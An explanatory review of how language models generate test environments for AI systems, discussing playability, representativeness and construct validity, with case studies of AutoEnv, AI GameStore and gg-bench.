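# Validity of AI evaluation tasks generated by language models: playability, representativeness and construct validity

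## How a language model builds a test environment, and what makes the test valid

Researchers now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write software that tests other AI systems, such as small games, copies of websites, simulated offices and command-line puzzles. The AI system being tested acts inside the program, the program scores the result, and people treat the score as a measure of some ability, such as planning. The test is valid to the extent that evidence supports this interpretation. The program may crash, its goal may be impossible to reach, or luck may determine the outcome. Even a test without these faults may not resemble anything people do, or may reward a different ability from the one it is meant to measure.

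### The parts of an environment

In this field, an environment is a program that shows an AI system a situation, accepts its actions, changes state by fixed rules and returns a result. The formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) writes it as six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, τ). An invented game, Orchard, illustrates what the letters stand for. An apple picker starts at a gate in the south-west corner of a six-by-six grid and has 20 moves.

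| Part | In Orchard |
|---|---|
| States (S) | The picker's square, the apples left on each tree, the apples in the basket, the moves left |
| Actions (A) | North, south, east, west, pick |
| Transition rule (T) | A step shifts the picker one square; a pick moves one apple from the tree on that square to the basket; each costs one move. A pick at a bare tree wastes the move |
| Reward (R) | One point for each apple in the basket if the picker gets back to the gate, otherwise nothing |
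| Observations (Ω) | A map of the trees and their apples, with the basket and the moves left |
| End condition (τ) | The picker steps back onto the gate, or the moves run out |

Suppose a picker has 20 moves to gather apples and return to the gate. A tree four squares north of the gate has one apple, and a tree five squares east and three north of the gate has four. A picker who walks straight to the tree with four apples uses eight moves to get there, four to pick and eight to return, and scores four. A picker who stops at the nearer tree first has enough moves left to pick only one apple from the other and scores two, so the game seems to test planning.

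A task is a goal inside the environment, such as "bring home four apples from this level", together with the rule for deciding whether the player met it. The verifier is the code or model that applies the rule. The harness is the software that connects the tested model to the game and controls what the model sees, how often it acts and how much of its own history it keeps.

### From theme to finished test

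AutoEnv is a typical example. The generator (the language model that writes the environment) expands a theme of a line or two into a description of goals, rules and rewards, and then into a structured file. Coding agents, which are language models that can run the code they write, use this file to produce four things: the environment; a program that makes new levels; a validator that checks each level and estimates the highest possible reward; and instructions for the player. The agents then run the code, collect the error messages and edit the code until the tests pass or a fixed budget runs out.

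Zhang and colleagues then filter the environments in three steps. First, a simple agent plays each environment briefly, and they remove those that crash or hang. Second, the level maker has to produce levels that pass the validator, which checks, for instance, that a player can reach the goal. Third, two models of unequal strength, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, play each environment, and it is removed if the weaker model consistently scores higher. Of 100 themes, 90 gave environments that ran, 87 of those gave valid levels, and 65 passed the comparison between the two models. The team kept 36 for variety and suitable difficulty and tested seven models on them, which scored from 12% to 49% of the estimated maximum. Human review of the themes may help a good deal, since 20 of the 25 themes that people had reviewed passed all three steps, compared with 45 of the 75 that a model wrote alone,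 though with numbers this small some of the gap could be chance.

Some generators start from existing material. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes pipelines that wrap existing problems in code and others that build simplified copies of real systems. AI GameStore belongs to the second group because it works from games that people already play. A language model made up the two-player games in gg-bench, which therefore belongs with AutoEnv among the environments generated from scratch.

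The verifier needs closer checking than the rest of the code, because a bad one produces no error message. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), one task is to sort a list of apartments by price and give the name and price of the first. A program inspects the final state of the site and returns pass or fail. Such a program can be exact and still check the wrong thing. An Orchard verifier that checked only whether the picker was at the gate would pass a player who never picked an apple. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes a simple safeguard that requires every test to run and to fail on the untouched starting state. This would catch the Orchard fault, since the picker starts at the gate, but it would miss a verifier that accepted one apple when the task required four.

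Weak verifiers seem to be common. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that a language model, GPT-5.4, audited three pools of command-line environments and found that only 35.8%, 10.1% and 3.3% of the environments, respectively, had no faults. The most common fault in all three pools was a verifier that passes work that does not solve the task. The exact percentages depend partly on GPT-5.4's judgement.

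### Why evaluators generate tasks

One reason to generate new tasks is that published ones can leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, was for a time among the most cited tests of AI coding. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the top score had reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on it in February, after finding that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference solution or verbatim details for some of the tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened such benchmarks for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. A model cannot have trained on a task that was generated after its training data was collected. This protection lasts only until the task is published, but the generator can then write another.

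Evaluators also run out of tests that still separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. Their index compares the best score s₁ with the fifth best s₅:

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, so S approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to SE. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an S of 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. That count depends on the team's choice to compute the noise as if each test had only the square root of its real number of items. Using the full number hardly changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. Keeping test items private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks in the sample were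 private. Fully synthetic benchmarks show little saturation so far, but they are too new for that to mean much.

Generating environments with a language model is also much cheaper than building them by hand. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, or about eight cents each, whereas a person needs hours to build a single task. AutoEnv's average of $4.12 is about fifty times higher but still far less than hours of wages.

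A fault rate in machine-written tasks means little without the rate in the tasks they would replace, because existing benchmarks can also have many faults. When OpenAI audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

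### Written rules and improvised ones

In the designs described so far, a language model writes the environment's code once and isn't involved after that. A language model can also act as the environment itself, reading each action and generating what happens next. This takes far less work to set up because nobody has to program the rules. But *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulations, notes that with code, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and other people can inspect the rules and replay a game.

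*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models simulate an environment. It took 400 single steps from 167 coded environments and gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the complete current state, the action and the code that carries out the action. The models had to predict the reply and the new state. They got the state right in 99% to 100% of cases where the action changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% of cases where it changed something, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on. In one case, four models rejected an action to record three wildlife sightings for reasons that appear nowhere in the code, such as a duplicate within one minute, though the sightings were more than eleven days apart.

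The player may not notice that the state is wrong, which is a worse problem for a test. On steps with three or more changes, 50% to 64% of the wrong states from four of the models came with a reply identical to the correct one. In Orchard, the player would read "you pick an apple" while the apple stayed on the tree. Some of the measured failures are due to strict marking, since a single wrong clock reading makes the whole state count as wrong, and newer models may do better. But Liu and colleagues gave the models the full state at every step, whereas a model improvising an environment often has to reconstruct it from the conversation.

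### From score to claim

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) judges psychology's theory of test validity far more mature than anything in AI benchmarking. The theory's central term, "construct", comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly but that is assumed to affect test performance. Their example is a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test only to predict sweating requires no interpretation. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. For example, the scores should correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness but not with career aims.

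"Planning" in an AI system is a construct in this sense. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), added that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test itself, so the same set of Orchard levels can support a modest claim but fail to support an ambitious one. Messick also adopted the idea, from Cronbach and the measurement theorist Michael Kane, that validation is an argument that needs evidence wherever a step is open to doubt. For a generated environment, the argument has roughly five steps: the environment runs by its rules, players can complete it, better play earns better scores, its tasks sample the activities the claim is about, and success depends on the named ability. Playability covers the first three steps, and representativeness covers the fourth. Construct validity in Messick's broad sense covers all five, though it is most often discussed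 separately in connection with the last.

Orchard can fail at any of these steps and still pass the others. Suppose the rules say that picking at a bare tree only wastes a move, but the code crashes instead. Players can still complete every level, and good planners still do better because they rarely pick at a bare tree. However, a player who makes that mistake now loses the whole level instead of one move.

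A generated environment can run correctly and still contain tasks that no player can complete. Suppose a game gives the player 20 moves to walk to a tree, pick from it and walk back. In a fifth of the levels, the only tree is in the far corner, ten moves away, so the task takes 21 moves. The other levels separate strong players from weak ones quite well, but even a flawless planner fails one level in five, and a reader may blame poor planning. Checking that the program runs will not find such tasks. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), GPT-5 had up to 256 attempts at each of 555 generated machine-learning tasks that had passed a test run, and it found no valid solution for 72 of them (13%). Some of those 72 may be feasible but hard, since even 256 failed attempts do not prove that a task is impossible.

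If the apple picker has 200 moves instead of 20, every player collects every apple. The game still runs and players can finish it, but it has no skill gradient, meaning that stronger players no longer reliably score above weaker ones. AutoEnv's match between two models checks for only the crudest form of this fault, since an environment where the two tie still passes. The filter also removes environments that contradict the expected order, which partly explains why GPT-4o-mini later scores below DeepSeek-V3.1 on the remaining ones.

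Even if Orchard works as it should, it may not show how well a model would plan deliveries for a shop, because real deliveries involve cancelled orders and customers who are out, and Orchard has neither. Cronbach and Meehl's remedy is to define the universe of relevant items and sample from it systematically. A language model that generates themes without such a plan isn't sampling systematically, so a thousand levels of Orchard are no more representative than ten. Messick separates two meanings of "representative" that are often blurred: whether the choice of tasks reflects the domain, and whether each task faithfully reproduces its real counterpart. Even the choice of tasks can be based on what people spend most of their time on or on what distinguishes experts, and these can differ. Li and colleagues find that evaluators have well-established ways to check that a generated environment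 works, but that methods for judging its diversity and its fidelity to real settings remain preliminary.

Orchard appears to require planning, but that appearance is weak evidence that it does. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) would class it as face validity. One of the two threats to validity that Messick names is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. An Orchard player sees the whole map at the start and nothing unexpected happens, so a single plan is enough. Planning also includes revising the plan when something goes wrong, and a high Orchard score doesn't show that a player can do this.

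Messick's other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can lower scores, as when a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading. Similarly, a harness that rejects "Pick" because it expects "pick" can lower a good planner's score. Construct-irrelevant variance can also raise scores. Messick's example is a sight-reading exam in which the performer already knows the piece, and a leaked test item has the same effect. If the generator always puts the richest tree in the north-east, a model that has learned this pattern can head there without planning. Better players still score higher in such a game, but they are better at something other than planning.

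Correlations can help to expose this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. If scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate no more strongly with scores on another than with scores on geography trivia, there is little reason to think that either benchmark measures mathematics in particular. A direct experiment can provide stronger evidence, and AutoEnv includes one. Eight of its 36 environments have deliberately misleading wording, so that poison heals and water harms. The seven models averaged about 41% on these and 35% on the ordinary ones, so misleading wording appeared to make games easier. Zhang and colleagues then reversed the wording of ordinary environments without changing the rules, and scores fell by 68.8%. They suggest that the generator had probably built simpler games whenever it wrote misleading ones.

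## Theoretical arguments about which environments a test should contain

Anyone who calls a set of test environments representative needs to say which population it represents and how much each part of that population counts. This weighting can change which model scores higher. Suppose Orchard comes in two versions, one that shows the picker the whole map and one that shows a tree only when the picker stands next to it. Model A scores 80% on the open version and 40% on the hidden one, while model B scores 60% on both. If three quarters of the levels are open, A wins by 70% to 60%. If three quarters are hidden, B wins by 60% to 50%. Choosing between the two mixes requires an argument about what the score will be used for.

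### Every computable environment

The most ambitious proposal leaves nothing out. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then take the range to be every environment that a computer program can describe, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

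Here Υ(π) is the score of agent π, E is the set of environments, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

A test that covers infinitely many environments has to weight them unequally, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best bet. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. The weights are meant to reward agents that make the simpler guess. A simple environment isn't necessarily easy, though, and one with intricate rules is trivial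 if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The measure gives sensible results for some extreme cases. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher because it gains a little reward in almost every environment.

But the weights shrink extremely fast as programs get longer. A 1,000-bit program is only 125 characters long, and its weight is already below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The games in gg-bench are much longer, averaging about 125 lines of code. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The exact threshold is debatable, but one must exist because the weights add up to a finite total, so all the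 environments beyond a certain complexity together contribute almost nothing to the score.

The length of a program also depends on the reference computer, which is roughly the language the program is written in. Legg and Hutter expected this choice to matter little for highly capable agents if the reference computer was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this is not guaranteed in general. In one example, the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to no reward forever, and the weighting gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. They also show that an agent that does nothing can get arbitrarily close to the top score under some weighting. They consider such weightings unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory definition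 of a natural one.

A language model that writes games also has weights of this kind, although nobody chose them, and using a different model can change the mix of games. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) built gg-bench with OpenAI's o1 and then ran the same pipeline with GPT-4o. The o1 games were much more varied. Only ten of the GPT-4o games survived the filters, and eight of those were near-copies of tic-tac-toe.

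### Only games

Nobody can calculate the universal score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, keep the weighting by simplicity but restrict the environments to games. They define a game as a system of rules with a measurable outcome that an agent can influence. Games have scores, run quickly and leave room for both beginners and experts to improve. Schaul and colleagues also think that some game exists for virtually every human cognitive task.

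A language for describing games replaces the reference computer, and the complexity of a game becomes

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

where l is the length of the description and τ is the computing time that one round takes. The evaluator draws games at random with probability proportional to 2^(−K) and averages the agent's results, so the estimate gets better the longer the test runs. The agent has a fixed time budget for each game and decides for itself when to stop practising and play for the score.

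This makes the test practical, but the result now depends on the description language. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition and six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. Random draws from the two languages would produce very different mixes of games. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer several competitions with different languages to a single official test.

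Schaul and colleagues also address the objection that most randomly drawn games will be meaningless. They answer that every agent fails the impossible games and any half-competent agent masters the trivial ones, so neither kind affects the ranking. That seems right about the ranking, but both kinds still affect the score. Suppose 80 of 100 games are impossible or trivial, and an agent wins half of the other 20. Its score can be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on how many of the 80 are trivial. The comparison between agents also depends on only 20 games, so it is much noisier than it looks. Schaul and colleagues do suggest first testing games automatically for basic playability, which is roughly what AutoEnv's filters do.

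They defend simplicity weighting by arguing that complex games are so numerous that together they still carry substantial weight, and that short rules can produce a deep game such as Go. The first argument holds only up to the threshold described above, but the second is a good one.

### People and a simple program take the same test

These proposals had received very little testing when Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified test of this type to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department (*Comparing humans and AI agents*, 2011). They also gave it to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation.

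Each test had seven generated environments, each with three to nine cells linked by randomly assigned moves. Two computer-controlled figures, Good and Evil, moved through the cells, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones. The player could see everything on the board but was not told which figure was which, and had 20 to 80 steps per environment to work out the pattern and use it to collect rewards. The interface for people used neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull could have revealed which figure was Evil.

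The people scored 0.237 and Q-learning scored 0.259 on a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages 0. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). Both did worse when the movement patterns were more complex, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning, so the scores were not just noise.

The set-up helped the program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, with 1,000 practice sessions each, and kept a good one, while the people had no such preparation. Twenty people is also a small sample, and finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equal. Still, the test didn't show the large gap between university staff and Q-learning that a test of general intelligence ought to show.

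Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly attribute the similar scores of people and Q-learning to the choice of environments. Favouring short descriptions makes very simple patterns common, and they argue that it rules out rich interaction even in the complex cases. The agents Good and Evil never react to the player, and people can use little of what they know about the world. A defender of the universal measure could instead accept the result. Legg and Hutter had themselves wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. That reply is consistent, but if people and Q-learning really have about the same amount of what the test measures, then the test doesn't measure what most readers would understand by "intelligence".

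### Worlds with other agents in them

In the same year, much the same team proposed a replacement in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011). They point out that a randomly drawn program will almost never contain other agents, so the universal measure is a bit like a test of intelligence for life on Mars. They cite research in which chimpanzees and human children had similar abilities with space, quantities and causes, but the children had better social skills, a difference that a test without other agents would miss.

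Their alternative is the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. It starts with a simple world and a population of randomly drawn agents. At every step each agent may die, with probability

d = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

where R is its average reward so far, between −1 and 1, and δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, for instance, the least successful agent possible has a 51% chance of dying and the most successful has a 1% chance. New random agents take the place of the dead. Now and then a new world replaces the old one while the agents stay, so an agent that suits only one world doesn't last. The longer the process runs, the more likely it is that a player drawn into one of these worlds will meet capable company.

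"Realistic" here means social. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn against simply copying the surroundings of human adults or children, because the choice would be arbitrary and the test would be useless for systems far beyond human level. But their own distribution cannot be computed, and it leaves the evaluator to choose the number of agents, the number of steps and the death rate. As a practical substitute, they suggest building tests in stages, with agents that did well at one stage becoming the other players at the next. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, followed this up by placing several learning algorithms together in cooperative and competitive settings.

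*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions a smaller change, measuring the complexity of an environment relative to some stock of world knowledge. A game about shopkeeping takes a long program if money and customers have to be defined from scratch, and a much shorter one if the stock already includes them. This would give more weight to environments that resemble the human world, but someone still has to decide what goes into the stock.

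### Games that people enjoy

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) want to sample from the "Multiverse of Human Games", meaning all the games that people could design and other people could enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create them and pass them on. They contrast this with the universal distribution, which gives most of its weight to games that nobody would build or want to play.

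Many animals learn through play, and Ying and colleagues argue that people design games and hand them down partly as preparation for real challenges. On this view, a culture's games condense the skills its members need, and cover a broader range of them than any committee of benchmark designers could. People are unlikely to keep enjoying a game that nobody can learn or in which practice makes no difference, so popular games should tend to be playable and to have a skill gradient. Since people can play all of these games, an evaluator can also compare a model with people who had the same amount of time.

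Hernández-Orallo, who co-authored the AI GameStore paper, had warned in 2011 against copying human surroundings. The two positions are compatible because the earlier work sought a definition of intelligence that would apply to any being, whereas AI GameStore is meant to measure "human-like general intelligence", for which a human population is a principled choice.

The team's sample is much narrower than the Multiverse. The team started with the top 100 games in each of five App Store categories (action, adventure, casual, puzzle and board) in each of 15 countries, a total of 7,500 entries, and added 500 independent games from Steam. It then kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. From these, a language model selected the 100 that suit a few minutes of play, can be written in JavaScript, produce a score and need little specialised knowledge.

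Each selection step makes the sample less like the population in the argument. Charts depend on advertising and on who owns a phone, and ratings come from people who chose the game. The time limit removes games that take an evening to play, and the knowledge rule excludes poker. Ying and colleagues mention strategic planning in conflicts between several parties and the social dynamics of role-playing games when explaining why games prepare people for life, but neither strategy nor role-playing is among the five categories. They acknowledge that the first 100 games are mostly casual and cover a restricted range, which they plan to widen. For now, a score supports claims only about short, popular, casual games.

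Even a perfect sample of games could underrepresent useful work, because much of that work, such as reconciling accounts, is dull, and game designers have good reason to leave dull parts out. Ying and colleagues cite research that links gameplay to better attention and spatial skills, but that research is about people. People learn chess with a general-purpose mind, whereas Deep Blue relied on search and a great deal of stored chess knowledge. Schaul and colleagues recall that researchers once expected progress in chess to carry over to real-world problems, and that it didn't. So even if games are excellent training for people, that doesn't show that a machine's score on them predicts much else.

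### Games that nobody has seen

Verma and colleagues worry instead that a language model may play chess well by reproducing what it has read, since the web contains millions of chess games. They define general intelligence as the ability to generalise and act in unfamiliar situations, so a good result in a familiar game is ambiguous even if many people enjoy the game. More results from familiar games won't resolve the ambiguity. They therefore have a language model invent games that are meant to differ from those common in training data, and generate new ones whenever the old ones leak into training data.

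This is a serious problem for AI GameStore, which rebuilds popular games. Ying and colleagues keep 90% of the rebuilt games private, so a model can't have seen the new code, but it may still have read a strategy guide to the original. However, the team also lets people invent variants with new mechanics, and Ying had already argued for testing with unfamiliar games in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025), so the two camps' views differ less than their benchmarks do.

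It is easier to claim that a test's games are new than to show it. *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, proposes a "Gardner test", named after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner, in which an AI system learns the rules only when the game begins. But the test would start with games such as Connect Four and Hex, which are already described in language models' training data. The games in gg-bench are less familiar, though not always new. In one of them, Isolation, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, and whoever leaves the other without a move wins. Mathematicians have studied this game for decades under the name Dawson's chess. A generator trained on human writing will tend to produce games like this that people already know. Verma and colleagues' argument most needs evidence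 of how original the games are and whether models do worse on the more original ones, but they leave measuring both to future work.

Novelty alone doesn't make a game's score meaningful. Anyone can produce an unfamiliar game by drawing rules at random, and the environments with Good and Evil were close to that. None of the 20 people could have known them in advance, yet the test failed to separate people from Q-learning. A new game also needs a link to the ability being tested, such as evidence that success requires planning several moves ahead. Verma and colleagues also concede that two-player zero-sum games can't test social intelligence, and this limitation applies to novel games too.

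Whether a model's use of memory makes a test less valid depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how well a model adapts to the unknown, score differences that come from remembered strategies are construct-irrelevant variance. But remembering thousands of contracts is part of the skill of drafting ordinary ones, so a test of that skill would underrepresent the construct if it removed every familiar element.

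An evaluator should be able to keep drawing tests from the games people play and still find out how much memory contributes to a model's score. The evaluator could take a popular game, change one rule so that the usual strategy fails, and give both versions to people and models. If the models' scores fall far more than those of people who know the original equally well, familiarity probably explains much of the models' success at the original. The altered game has to be about as hard as the original for players who know neither, which the evaluator can check by testing people who have never played either version.

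## A benchmark written entirely by a language model: gg-bench

gg-bench puts the case for unfamiliar games into practice with almost no human involvement. OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules of every game, the program that runs it and the note that explains its moves. Verma and colleagues wrote the prompts and the automatic filters and later looked closely at ten of the finished games, but no person's judgement decided which games went in. That makes gg-bench a good case for asking how much automatic checks can establish by themselves.

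### From rulebook to opponent

o1 wrote each rulebook for gg-bench from a prompt that called for a new two-player, turn-based command-line game. The game had to be easy to code, end quickly and have no draws. A skilled player had to be able to beat an unskilled one consistently, and the game could not resemble Go, Nim, tic-tac-toe or chess. o1 answered this prompt 1,000 times without seeing its other answers. It then turned each rulebook into a Python program, following an example tic-tac-toe program in the prompt, and wrote a note on which number stands for which move. The model fees came to $1,162, or about $9 for each game that reached the final benchmark.

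In one of these games, Reach 27, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total. Whoever makes exactly 27 wins, and whoever goes over loses. A player who leaves the total at 17 can force a win, because if the opponent adds x, the player can add 10 − x. The same reply turns 7 into 17, so the first player can always win by opening with 7. The game is a reasonable small test of working backwards from a goal, although it belongs to the same family of counting games as Nim, which the prompt had ruled out.

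Verma and colleagues then used three filters to remove broken games. A keyword filter rejected any program that used Python's exponent operator in its list of possible moves. In a word game, the number of moves grows exponentially with the length of the word, and no agent could practise enough to learn it. An execution filter ran each program with random players choosing from its own list of legal moves, and rejected it if it crashed. For the timeout filter, GPT-4o-mini played the games, and the team dropped those that ran past 100 moves or an hour and a half, or that raised errors more than 20% of the time. Early trials had shown the need for this filter, because o1 often coded the winning condition wrongly, so that a game never ended.

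These filters are good at finding crashes and endless games but poor at finding wrong rules. *RTSGameBench* (2026), which evaluates generated strategy games, notes that a game can run without errors and still not behave as its designer intended. Victory and defeat may also depend on situations that a single play-through never reaches.

For each remaining game, the team trained an agent by self-play, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program plays both sides. Training lasted a million steps, and the team saved a copy of the agent after each quarter. The four copies then played one another. To prove that every game in the benchmark has a beatable opponent, the team kept a game only if one copy beat another more than 80% of the time. The loser of the most lopsided pairing became the opponent that language models face. This left 126 games, in which the winning copies won 91% of their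 matches on average.

### Which games survived

About one in eight games survived overall, but the rate varied greatly by type. The last column below gives each type's survival rate, calculated by multiplying its share of the final 126 games by 126 and dividing by its number of games in the original 1,000.

| Type | Share of the 1,000 | Share of the 126 | Implied survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
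| Number | 20.3% | 36.7% | 23% |
| Board | 33.2% | 27.6% | 10% |
| Combat | 31.1% | 9.4% | 4% |
| Chance | 6.9% | 11.7% | 21% |
| Card | 3.5% | 14.6% | about half |

Roughly 46 of 203 number games survived, compared with 12 of 311 combat games. The figures are approximate because a language model, o3-mini, sorted the games into types, and the card row is based on only about 35 original games. Almost no games survived in a few smaller types, such as puzzles about completing a pattern.

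Verma and colleagues suspect that number games did well because they are the easiest to code, and this seems likely. Reach 27 needs only one variable and a couple of comparisons, while a combat game needs health points, a list of spells, an order in which their effects apply and a rule for when both fighters die at once, and o1 can get any of these wrong. Secret choices could also have contributed to the loss of combat games, but they probably weren't the main reason, because many card games have hidden information too and card games survived more often than any other type. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write game programs and found that games with hidden information remained the hardest.

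Some combat games may have failed at the last step even if their code was correct. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can gain an advantage over a player who chooses at random, so two competent agents stay close to even and the game fails the 80% rule. Elemental Clash, one of the combat games that passed, has spells that beat one another in the same circular way. The rule also removes any game so deep that the agent learns nothing in a million steps of training, because all four copies then play equally badly. It can also remove very easy games, if all four copies have mastered them. The paper doesn't report how many games of each type each filter removed, so it's unclear how much of the shift is due to coding errors and how much to the agents.

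Whatever the cause, the final set is a poor sample of the games o1 invents, let alone of games in general. More than a third of a model's score now comes from number games, so a model that is good at arithmetic has an advantage it wouldn't have had on the original 1,000 games. This matters because Verma and colleagues present gg-bench as a test of general reasoning. An evaluator could restore the original mix by giving combat games more weight, but then a dozen games would decide almost a third of the score.

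The surviving games are at least fairly different from one another. A plagiarism detector scored the similarity of their programs from 0 to 1. The median game's closest match scored 0.41, while the plagiarised programs in the detector's own examples have a median of 0.72. But the detector compared the games only with each other, and Isolation isn't the only old game in the set. In Light Out Duel, players switch off one light or two neighbouring lights in a row of seven, and whoever switches off the last one wins. This is the same game as Kayles, which is more than a century old.

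GPT-4o also wrote 1,000 games in its run of the pipeline, and ten passed the filters. Eight were near-copies of tic-tac-toe, and the other two were counting races much like Reach 27. Much of this sameness may come from the filters rather than from a lack of variety in what GPT-4o wrote. The coding prompt included a complete tic-tac-toe program, so GPT-4o was most likely to code a game correctly if it was close to tic-tac-toe. The paper doesn't describe the 1,000 games before filtering, so readers can't check this explanation.

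In the rerun, o1 wrote far more games that passed the filters than GPT-4o did. Verma and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that better models write better and harder games, and suggest that gg-bench may therefore be "future-proof". But they report no win rates on GPT-4o's ten games, so the rerun doesn't show that o1's games were harder, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

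### Whether the programs follow the rulebooks

The team picked 10 of the 126 games at random, read their rules and code, and played them. All ten programs matched their rulebooks. In one of the games, Divide and Conquer, players divide a shared number by one of its prime factors until someone reaches 1. The program only includes the primes up to 50, so it could fail if the number were very large, but players learn about the fixed list from the note on the moves.

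A check of ten games is too small to rule out faults in many of the others. If a share p of the games had faults, the chance of finding none in ten would be (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is roughly 30 of the 126 games. If a stricter reader counted the list of primes as a fault, one of the ten games would be faulty and the upper bound would rise to 39%. To get the bound below 5%, the team would have had to check 59 games and find no faults.

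A mismatch between rules and code would be particularly harmful here because it would affect only the language models. The trained agents learn from the program, not the rulebook, so if the program is wrong they learn the wrong game, and one copy can still beat another 80% of the time. Suppose the code for Reach 27 gave the win to whoever goes over 27. The agents would soon learn to race past 27, while a language model following the rulebook would avoid going over and lose. The game would pass every filter, and the model's losses would look like bad strategy. Models get a list of legal moves at every turn, which protects them from some mismatches but not from a wrong winning condition.

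Even the coding prompt has a mistake of this kind. It specifies a reward of −10 for a valid move, but the example program below it gives −10 for an invalid one. In the games the team checked, o1 evidently followed the example.

Serapio and colleagues used an additional safeguard that takes little effort. They had a strong language model read only the rules of a game and write about five short scenarios, such as a winning move or an attempt at an illegal one, which the program then had to reproduce. The model that writes the scenarios may misread the rules in the same way as the model that wrote the code, but the check would probably catch errors like the one imagined for Reach 27.

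### The scores of 2025

Seven models each played every game 30 times against the chosen agent, for a total of 3,780 matches per model. o1, which also wrote the games, won 36.3%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o3-mini 31.1%. The four models that don't reason at length before answering did much worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 9.5%, GPT-4o 8.9%, GPT-4o-mini 7.6% and Llama-3.3-70B 7.4%. The order at the top is uncertain because o1's 95% interval is about six points either way.

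That interval is wide for 3,780 matches. If every game had been equally hard, it would have been about 1.5 points. It is probably wider because o1's results varied so much from game to game, with a standard deviation of around 34 points. An average of 36% could therefore mean that o1 wins nearly every match in some games and hardly any in others, rather than being mediocre at all of them.

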